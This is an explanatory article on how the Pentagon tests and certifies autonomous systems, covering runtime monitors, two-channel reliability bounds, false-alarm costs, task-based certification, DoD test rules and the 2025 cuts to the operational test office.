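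Even rules about physical motion can be hard to prove. Clark and colleagues report that for a very simple class of systems combining software with continuous change, no general procedure can decide whether the system will ever reach a given region. Engineers can often use a cautious approximation instead, but the monitor then intervenes earlier than necessary.

Dario and colleagues built three monitors for the runway detector. The one best suited to proof checked the aircraft's position and angle against a fixed landing cone that began three nautical miles from the runway. Engineers can verify and certify rules like these. The detector was also meant to operate only in clear daylight without fog or rain, but the image collection held no record of the weather. Adding fog to an image did not change the recorded position, so this monitor could not detect the fog.

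The monitors that might detect fog had to learn their limits from data. One compared each image's brightness, colour saturation and two measures of detail with those of the training images. The other checked for unusual values inside the vision model. Combining monitors reduced the residual hazard, which measures dangerous images that get through, from 0.202 to 0.127. The availability cost, which measures safe images wrongly rejected, was 0.275. Removing a little over a third of the hazard is useful, but it is far below the 99 per cent that the drone's commander needs. No one could have established the size of this reduction by proof.

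This is why the worked example in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) uses machine learning only in a sensor and not in the "guards", which detect when the system is about to leave its permitted limits. Engineers need more confidence in the guards than in the sensor, and learned guards might be impossible to verify. Guards built without machine learning can be proved correct, but they still depend on the learned sensor's output.

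### When two failure rates can be multiplied

A few hundred trials each of the drone and a separate checker would be enough if the two failed independently. If each were wrong about one road in 100, both would be wrong about only one in 10,000. But they examine the same roads, and their failures are seldom independent because some roads are harder than others.

Suppose one patrol in ten takes place in snow. The drone and the checker are each wrong on 10 per cent of snowy patrols and never wrong otherwise, so each has an overall failure rate of one in 100. Even if their mistakes in snow are unrelated, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all patrols, or one in 1,000. That is ten times the rate that simple multiplication gives. The correct formula is:

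chance that both fail = (drone's failure rate × checker's failure rate) + covariance

The covariance measures how far the conditions that are hard for the system are also hard for the monitor. In this example it is 0.0009, nine times the product. Testers rarely know its value, and measuring it directly would mean counting joint failures, which would again require the 30,000 patrols.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a special case in which multiplication is legitimate. Their example was Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two protection systems could shut down the reactor. The main system had about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. It was required to fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needs to shut down). The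 other system was hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

Littlewood and Rushby call such a simple system "possibly perfect". A perfect system, in their sense, will never suffer a critical failure from a design fault, however long it runs. They therefore ask how likely the simple system is to be imperfect, not how often it fails. Let *a* be the chance that the complex system, A, fails on a randomly chosen demand, and *b* the chance that the simple system, B, is imperfect. Their argument runs:

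1. The reactor is unprotected only if A and B fail on the same demand.
2. A perfect B never fails, so this can happen only if A fails and B is imperfect.
3. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
4. B's perfection or imperfection is a fixed fact about its design. If *a* and *b* are known, A's failure on today's demand reveals nothing about whether B has a fault.
5. The chance that both fail is therefore at most *a* × *b*.

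The fourth step doesn't work for the drone and its checker. Unlike a design fault in a circuit, a checker's failure can be caused by that day's snow.

If a simple monitor takes the role of B, a drone that fails on one patrol in 100 needs a monitor whose chance of being imperfect is at most one in 100. Littlewood and Rushby consider chances between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for a suitably simple and thoroughly analysed design. Testers would then need to fly only enough patrols to establish the drone's own failure rate, perhaps several hundred instead of 30,000.

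The bound needs a correction if A and B share a sensor, or if their designers misunderstood the same requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for such common causes:

chance of system failure ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *a* × *b*

If *C* is one in 100,000, *a* is one in 1,000 and *b* is one in 100, the total is about two in 100,000. Half of that comes from the common causes, and engineers could not reduce that half by improving A or B separately.

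The reduction in trials also depends on expert judgement, because *b* is hard to observe. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledged that nobody yet had experience of assessing it. *b* also behaves differently from an ordinary failure rate. Suppose there is one chance in 100 that the drone's monitor has a fault. In the worst case, a fleet with the fault would suffer an undetected failure on one patrol in 100, while a fleet without it would suffer none. The average over both possibilities is one in 10,000, but neither fleet would fail at that rate.

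Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* examines how assessors should handle their doubts about the two numbers, *a* and *b*. One of the paper's results gives the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95 per cent sure that *a* is below one in 10,000, and 90 per cent sure that *b* is too, can be 85 per cent sure that the whole system fails less than once in 100 million demands.

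A learned self-estimate can rarely serve as B. Its developers expect it to be wrong sometimes, so its chance of being imperfect is 1. The bound becomes *a* × 1, so adding the monitor does not lower it. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, extended the reasoning to a "quasi-perfect" system, whose failures are rare enough to ignore in practice. A monitor that misses several failures in every hundred does not meet that standard. The self-estimate may also fail on the same inputs as the vision model, as tests under distribution shift have shown.

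Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make a similar distinction in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They separate systems with guards that engineers can assure, such as a fence around permitted airspace, from systems with guards that depend on AI perception. For the second group, they see no feasible way to confirm that the guard and the system fail independently. In their 2025 paper, they still allow AI checkers, since perception without AI is difficult, but want them to be "demonstrably more reliable" than the systems they monitor. Without a proof, engineers would need trials to show that the checkers are more reliable.

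### What false alarms cost

A low miss rate is worth little without a low rate of false alarms. Suppose the drone fails on 1 per cent of patrols, and its monitor catches 99 per cent of the failures but also raises the alarm on 5 per cent of successful patrols. In 10,000 patrols, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone fails | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Drone succeeds | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
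| Total | 594 | 9,406 | 10,000 |

Only 99 of the 594 alarms, or one in six, are real. Successful patrols are so much more common than failures that even a small false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. To make half the alarms real, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent.

If the drone turns back at every alarm, it makes five needless returns for each failure it catches. That is worthwhile if a wrong report does more than five times as much harm as a needless return, which is probably true of a drone that scouts for ambushes. But operators may stop obeying an alarm that is wrong five times in six. If they override one alarm in five at random, the effective miss rate rises from 1 per cent to about 21 per cent, and missed failures rise from one patrol in 10,000 to about one in 480.

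Designers can also program software to ignore alarms. In February 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate component monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored that component's low-fuel alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms.

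A false alarm can be more dangerous than the fault it reports. In May 1997, while the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls, the aircraft really was rolling at more than 40 degrees a second. A monitor classified that rate as faulty data because it was implausibly high, which triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the main flight displays.

The monitor on that flight did what its designers had specified, so a proof that it met its specification would not have exposed the problem. The problem was the rule, which was a poor indicator of faulty data. Littlewood and Rushby argue that the quality of such a rule varies with the circumstances, so engineers must assess how reliable it is, not whether it is perfect. Engineers can prove that the program applies the rule correctly, but they need other evidence that the rule is a good one.

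### How much verification a monitor can replace

Clark wanted to shift the burden of testing to the runtime mechanism, and there is a stronger case for doing so than the one he made. Nobody can fully verify the drone's learned parts, so the Pentagon can only field the drone with a monitor, field it without one, or not field it at all. A monitor deals with conditions as they arise, so its engineers don't have to guess how common each will be. It can also limit the harm from causes that no tester thought of.

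The evidence for a monitor may also last longer. Clark and colleagues hoped to develop a general mechanism that engineers could verify once and reuse on many systems, whereas evidence about a learned model starts to go out of date when the model is next updated. Bloomfield and Rushby believe that attempts to make AI itself trustworthy usually provide little credible assurance. For systems such as self-driving cars, they would treat the learned parts as untrusted black boxes and check them from outside.

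This case is convincing wherever engineers can state a limit and measure how close the system is to it. If the monitor and backup reliably keep the drone within its airspace limit, proving more about its learned controller would do little to make a breach less likely. But engineers still have to verify the monitor and the backup, and test whether the drone does its job. Even at its strongest, the case is for replacing one kind of advance verification with an easier one.

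Rushby was more cautious in 2008. He called his idea "runtime certification" but wrote that he was not arguing for runtime methods to replace assurance before deployment. He thought traditional methods had become so effective that accidents seldom happened within the anticipated operating envelope, so runtime checks would mainly be needed for unanticipated conditions. This is less true of learning systems, because a vision model can mistake a lorry for a shed on an ordinary clear day. Runtime checks are then needed for errors in expected conditions too, with less evidence from before deployment to support them.

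Rushby also suggested that engineers write down the assumptions behind their proofs and monitor them during operation, nine years before Neema asked DARPA's bidders for conditional evidence. In logical notation:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

With conditional evidence, engineers can prove that system S meets requirement R if assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold. They have to complete that proof before fielding the system, so conditional evidence extends advance verification but doesn't replace it.

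Some assumptions can't be monitored. In August 2005 the autopilot of a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, put the aircraft through wild movements after a motion-sensing unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers. The restart software assumed that at most one was faulty. Rushby judged that no monitor could feasibly have checked that assumption directly, because faulty components are not always detectable.

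False alarms also become more likely as the number of monitored assumptions grows. Suppose each of the 1,000 items of conditional evidence in Neema's final target had its own monitor, and each monitor independently raised one false alarm in 10,000 missions. Nearly one mission in ten would then have at least one false alarm.

The Department of Defense recommends runtime assurance in its 2025 autonomy guidebook, but lists "additional V&V requirements", meaning more verification and validation, among the drawbacks. It also describes defining a safety boundary with many dimensions, and checking it in real time, as a significant challenge. A programme that adds a monitor must verify the monitor too, so it benefits only if the monitor removes more work than it creates.

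### Three missions compared

An alarm prevents harm only if the fallback works. If the fallback fails on a share *f* of the occasions when the monitor calls for it, the rate of harmful failures is:

*p* × [*m* + (1 − *m*) × *f*]

When the drone has to stay inside its permitted airspace, engineers can prove the monitor's program correct and measure how the drone brakes. This can give them good evidence that *m* and *f* are small without observing thousands of failures. Suppose the learned controller would leave the airspace on one patrol in 100, there is one chance in 1,000 that the monitor or backup has a design fault, and false position readings defeat both on one patrol in 100,000. By Littlewood and Rushby's reasoning, the drone would cross the boundary on at most about two patrols in 100,000. Showing that with flights alone would take about 150,000 patrols. Testers still need flights to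 measure braking in wind and position errors.

Declining a doubtful identification is a harder case. The fallback is easy, since the drone can send the picture to its operator or mark the road as unchecked, so *f* may be small. But testers can estimate *m* only from failures. They can provoke enough failures to support a modest claim. If the monitor catches all of 29 representative failures, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in ten. A drone that fails on one patrol in 100 would then give an undetected wrong report on fewer than one patrol in 1,000.

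That would be an improvement, but it would not meet the commander's limit of one in 10,000. The claim also covers only failures like the 29, and a new pattern of camouflage might cause a failure unlike any of them. The monitor would not save the testers much work either, because they would still need to test the vision model thoroughly to discover which failures are representative.

An interceptor missile seconds from its target has no safe fallback, so *f* is 1 and the formula reduces to *p*. Even a monitor that noticed every failure would not make the interception more likely to succeed. Littlewood and Rushby's two-channel design suits systems with a safe state, such as a reactor that can shut down. In a system that must keep working, something else has to take over from any part the monitor shuts down. A second interceptor might do that. If the first fails in one engagement in 100, the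 monitor catches 99 per cent of those failures, and the second succeeds half the time, about one engagement in 200 still fails.

Designers could also put the check before launch, while the crew can still hold fire or choose another weapon. But such a check can use only what the crew and the missile's sensors can learn on the ground. If half of the failures have causes detectable before launch, even a perfect check leaves one failure in 200 firings. For those failures, the Pentagon has to rely on the testing it did before fielding the missile.

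## What Pentagon test guidance asks for now, and the other answers to the problem

The Pentagon's rules still require testing before fielding, even for systems that check themselves. Of the four most important documents, two are binding: the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, and the manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The other two, guidebooks from 2025, are advisory. CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon-funded technical information centre, explained in a briefing that directives, instructions and manuals set out what programmes have to do, while guidebooks help testers work out how.

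| Document | Date | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | January 2023 | Binding | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
| Manual 5000.101 | December 2024 | Binding | AI-enabled and autonomous systems, apart from reinforcement learning and generative AI |
| Guidebook on AI-enabled systems | February 2025 | Advice | Mainly machine learning and the systems that contain it |
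| Guidebook on autonomous systems | September 2025 | Advice | Military systems that act independently in the physical world |

The surveillance drone falls outside the directive because it is unarmed. The manual covers its vision model, which learned from labelled photographs, but would not cover the steering controller if its developers trained it by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The manual also does not cover agents built on language models. The general policy on operational testing still applies to such systems, but the manual has no procedures for testing them. The Department of Defense plans to add procedures when they mature.

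### What the binding rules require

The directive requires every autonomous weapon to go through rigorous verification and validation and realistic testing, however the Pentagon buys it. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against enemies who adapt. The standard depends on how much harm an unintended attack could do. The directive sets no failure rate and doesn't require tests of every possible state.

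One clause requires something close to runtime assurance. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from its operator before continuing. Engineers could build much of this with a clock, a position reading and a few lines of ordinary code. The clause doesn't require the weapon to estimate whether it has identified its target correctly.

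Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review, the officials must confirm that the programme has a way to monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, input data and use. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent. The waiver clause does not mention the testing requirements, which are in a separate section.

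The manual requires operational testers to keep back a set of test data that the developers never see. This set must resemble data from real operations and include examples unlike the training data. For the drone, these examples might be photographs of lorries in snow, taken after the developers had collected their training photographs in summer.

Testers could also use the withheld photographs to expose a self-assessment that shares the vision model's blind spot. They could compare the drone's stated confidence with its results on these pictures, which were not used to set that confidence. But the manual does not explicitly call for this check of calibration. The measures it lists as examples for a model are accuracy, precision (the share of reported vehicles that are real) and recall (the share of real vehicles that the model reports). Testers may add others, so a careful team could include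 calibration.

Test organisations must also support monitoring after fielding, such as automatic alerts and ways to disengage the system or return to an earlier version. They must make it possible to detect changes in the input data quickly. Testers also have to assess whether operators can recognise and respond to unexpected behaviour.

Neither the directive nor the manual lets a programme substitute a system's self-assessment for test results. The guidebooks cannot allow this either, because they are advisory and cannot override binding rules. A self-assessment can add evidence, and the binding rules require some checks during operation in addition to testing.

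The directive may soon change. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised text by early December. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing. The memorandum still requires tests of security and reliability, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

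### What the guidebooks advise

In its guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense accepts much of the argument that these systems can face too many situations to test them all. The guidebook describes traditional comprehensive testing as "no longer feasible for many AI components".

The guidebook's summary emphasises that testers should join a project early, use mathematical proof alongside physical trials, make sure requirements are testable, and help shape how troops will use the system. Runtime assurance appears later in the guidebook, but the summary does not list it among the main answers.

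The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems covers runtime assurance in its own section, as one of 29 methods. The section describes a "deterministic 'wrapper'" around the software under test that can take over and steer the system to safety. It emphasizes making trials safer. A test team could let the new controller fly the drone close to the edge of a test range because the wrapper would stop it from leaving. The same wrapper could then protect the drone after it is fielded.

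The guidebook lists many benefits, including faster test cycles, lower development costs, data that could support certification, and protection against corrupted code, but it gives no measurements for any of them. The drawbacks include a more complicated design, the computing power that monitoring uses, and the extra verification that a monitor needs.

The wrapper is supposed to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same response, but the guidebook allows its anomaly detector to use machine learning. A trained detector can be deterministic too, but its judgements can still be wrong.

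### Certifying one task at a time

A trainee pilot qualifies in stages, first flying alone in good weather and later adding night flying or a different aircraft. The Institute for Defense Analyses explored a similar licence for adaptive machines in the study that Young described in 2016. Task-based certification applies the same idea, and the 2025 autonomy guidebook describes it as gaining prominence.

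Testers divide a mission into tasks, build realistic scenarios for each and set measurable pass marks. They can base the marks on what trained people achieve, although suitable human standards do not always exist. A system that passes some tasks can go into limited service while its developers work on the rest.

This lets troops use a system early without claiming that it can do everything, and it lets testers withhold a certificate where the evidence is poor. But the comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because examiners know a great deal about how human skills carry over to new conditions and much less about how learned models behave. An examiner who watches a driver park in daylight can reasonably expect her to manage at dusk, whereas a learned model can pass a severe test and fail a milder one.

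Dividing the mission doesn't reduce the number of trials each claim needs, either. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence that the drone fails on fewer than one patrol in 100 need 299 successful patrols for each certificate. Five certificates would take about 1,500, unless the testers had good reason to use evidence from one task for another.

The more certificates there are, the more likely it is that testers will award one wrongly. Suppose the drone's true failure rate is exactly one in 100 on each of 20 tasks, so it should receive no certificates. It still has about a 5 per cent chance of completing each set of 299 patrols without a failure. On average, the testers would wrongly award one of the 20 certificates.

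The guidebook names other difficulties, including the cost of building realistic scenarios and the judgement needed to grade complex decisions. Someone also has to decide during a mission whether the drone is still doing a certified task. An operator can usually tell a town from an open road, but it is harder to tell when light haze has become thick, and a certificate for one may not cover the other.

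### Limiting where the system may work

Commanders can avoid many untested conditions by keeping the system out of them. The drone described earlier could face 7,200 combinations of conditions, based on five factors with a few categories each. Suppose commanders allow it to fly only in clear weather or haze, over desert or farmland, with the three lowest levels of clutter and a clean or newly replaced camera. They can't rule out any of the six kinds of enemy action, so 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 6, or 144, combinations remain. A team making ten flights a day could try each once in about two weeks.

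The restriction prevents the commander from flying some missions. If those conditions hold on only 40 per cent of days, the commander cannot use the drone on the other 60 per cent. The enemy may also learn the rules and move lorries through forests or in the rain. This may be acceptable for an unarmed drone, since the commander can send a patrol instead, but a missile defence system has to work when the attack comes.

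A narrower envelope brings the real conditions closer to the tested ones, so the measured failure rate is a better guide to how often the vision model will fail in use. The model can still make mistakes inside the envelope, such as taking a lorry for a shed over farmland on a clear day.

The owners also need to know when the drone has left the envelope. Time, place, wind and light are easy to measure without the vision model. Clutter is harder to measure, and nothing on board can check directly for a new kind of netting. The directive's limits on the time and area of an attack form a narrow envelope that is easy to measure. They keep a weapon from wandering, but it can still hit the wrong vehicle within those limits.

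### Testing after fielding

Continuous testing keeps gathering evidence after a system enters service. The programme records missions, looks for changes in the system or its surroundings, and orders new tests when it finds them. The manual requires programmes to have a monitoring plan and to state in advance what will trigger further testing. Under the directive, a change that creates a new operating state can also call for more tests, and some changes may require another operational test of the whole weapon.

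This deals with outdated evidence better than any amount of testing before fielding could. It also provides the real conditions that testers struggled to predict. But it exposes troops to faults that nobody has found, and testers learn little about a wartime enemy from peacetime patrols.

Knowing when the drone was wrong is the harder problem. An operator who checks its reports will soon discover that a "lorry" was a boulder, but may never hear about a lorry that the drone missed. To find missed lorries, analysts need evidence from another source, such as a ground patrol or a second aircraft.

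That makes detection slow. Suppose a fleet flies 1,000 patrols a month and analysts can establish the truth for 50 of them, chosen at random. If a change of season raises the failure rate from 1 to 3 per cent, the analysts still have about a 22 per cent chance of finding no failures that month. Finding one would be weak evidence of a change, because the old rate would produce at least one failure in 50 patrols about 40 per cent of the time.

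Software that compares the month's images with the training data would detect a change of season sooner, because it can use every image. It could not measure the extra failures caused by the snow. Analysts could best use such an alarm to decide which patrols to check first.

The autonomy guidebook also suggests plotting failures over time to predict when a system will be good enough. It warns that most models used for this do not account for changes in the environment. A curve based on the drone's improvement over the summer would therefore be a poor predictor of how it performs in its first winter.

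### Assurance cases

An assurance case combines the different kinds of evidence that certificates, restrictions and service records produce. Its main claim might be that the drone can report whether an open road is clear on a summer day. To support that claim, developers would argue that the vision model finds enough vehicles, that operators can tell when haze is too thick, and that the flight software will bring the aircraft home. Each supporting claim would need its own evidence, such as withheld photographs for the first and trials with ordinary troops for the second.

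Assurance cases let a reviewer see where the argument is weak. The autonomy guidebook and many safety engineers recommend them for that reason. The manual helps too, by having test organisations work on contracts that give them access to the developer's assurance documents.

However, an assurance case cannot supply evidence that nobody has gathered. Small doubts also add up, so if a claim depends on ten statements, each with a 1 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 10 per cent. The people who write the case usually want the system approved, and the drone's developers could present a tidy argument that never mentions snow. The value of a case therefore depends on an independent reviewer who will look for what its writers left out.

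All four approaches need some information from operation, but not the same information.

| Approach | What someone must find out during operation | Where the information could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Certification by task | Whether the present task has a certificate | Mission orders, a map or the operator |
| Narrower envelope | Whether conditions are still within the limits | Simple instruments, for limits on place, time and weather |
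| Continuous testing | What the system did and whether it was right | Recordings, checked against outside evidence |
| Assurance case | Whether changing assumptions still hold, if the case depends on any | Monitors or regular inspections |

None of them needs the machine to estimate its own chance of success. A good estimate could still help. Analysts could, for example, use it to pick out doubtful patrols to examine. They would also have to check some of the patrols the machine was confident about, because they would otherwise miss its overconfident mistakes.

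### Cuts to the test office

All of this requires people who can judge the evidence, and the Pentagon's central test office has had fewer of them since 2025. In May of that year, Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

Sources disagree about how many civilian posts the office had before the order. GAO's table of authorised civilian positions adds up to 89 before the order, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. A letter to Hegseth from members of Congress, released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), gives the starting figure as 126, citing slides from the same GAO report. By June 2025 the office had lost about two-thirds of its civilian posts if it started with 89, or about three-quarters if it started with 126. It had regained some by January 2026.

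The number of programmes it oversees also fell, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. If the list stayed at that length, there were about four programmes for each civilian post in January 2026, based on GAO's table, compared with about three before the cuts. The office also lost specialists. The group covering land warfare went from 19 positions to five, and the remaining staff told GAO they had to cover programmes outside their expertise.

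Hegseth justified the cuts by arguing that the office did redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of good weapons, according to Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. His argument has some merit, because the services have their own test teams and GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

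Critics reply that a service has reasons to present its own programme favourably. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, called the office an "honest broker" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Staff warned GAO that weapons might now reach troops with faults that nobody had documented. Their warning is not evidence that a particular weapon has failed, but undocumented faults are hard to count, so the absence of known cases is only mildly reassuring.

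Congress responded in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which requires the Secretary of Defense to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. In August 2026 the members who wrote to Hegseth argued that the Pentagon was not doing this. They also complained that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. Those reports let outsiders compare a programme's claims with an independent judgement.

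### The push for faster fielding

Much of the growth in weapons buying is in the "middle tier", a purchasing route that skips some of the usual steps. The office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts in February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Its staff feared that the services might use the route to avoid some tests. The directive and the manual still apply on this route, but a programme that the office does not oversee is less likely to have someone outside its own service check whether it followed them.

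The threat from small drones is one reason officials want to move quickly. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A November memo aimed to reform the long approval process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

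Delaying a weapon for more testing can lead to deaths, because even an imperfect weapon may be far better than none. Suppose a new weapon would stop half of all attacking drones, and the units waiting for it have no other defence. If 100 drones attack during another year of testing, 50 more will get through than if the units had the weapon.

But if nobody knows that the weapon stops only half, troops may believe it stops nine in ten and leave their shelters or give up other defences. Fielding it early could then do more harm than good. So even when the Pentagon is right not to wait for test results, it still needs those results so that it can tell troops how far to rely on the weapon.

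Testing earlier could ease the conflict. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations on test policy, including involving testers in planning a purchase, testing in repeated short cycles and using digital twins, which are computer models updated to match a particular system. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the congressional letter, it had not carried out any of them by August 2026. The cuts also left the central office with fewer testers to involve early.

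### Runtime checks with fewer testers

A shortage of testers makes runtime assurance more attractive. The autonomy guidebook suggests that it could reduce the need for large test teams and specialist knowledge, and that several programmes could share one system. This is plausible for a limit like the drone's airspace boundary. Once engineers have verified the monitor's software, they can reuse it on another aircraft if they measure how that aircraft brakes and how accurate its position readings are.

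The saving is much less likely for a monitor that estimates competence. Testers have to provoke realistic failures, withhold some data from the developers and judge whether both resemble what troops will meet. This work requires the specialist knowledge that the test office lost. The manual tells test organisations to automate as much as they can, and a computer could run the drone's monitor over a million stored images overnight, but testers would still have to judge whether those images lacked a kind of camouflage that the enemy had just begun to use.

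Checks after fielding depend on the same office. Under the directive, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets standards for collecting data on autonomous weapons in service and can direct further tests when a weapon changes. The cuts also interrupted a support contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, which manages the Pentagon's raw test data, and the office's staff had trouble accessing the data for about two months. The institute's researchers had written several of the main studies on testing autonomous systems, and CBS News reported that the institute had decided to reduce its workforce.

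GAO did not examine how the cuts affect runtime monitors, so the connection is an inference. But a programme manager in a hurry has an incentive to shorten the winter trials, and might cite the drone's high confidence in its own reports as a reason. Someone would then have to ask how often that confidence had been right in snow, and insist on test flights to find out.
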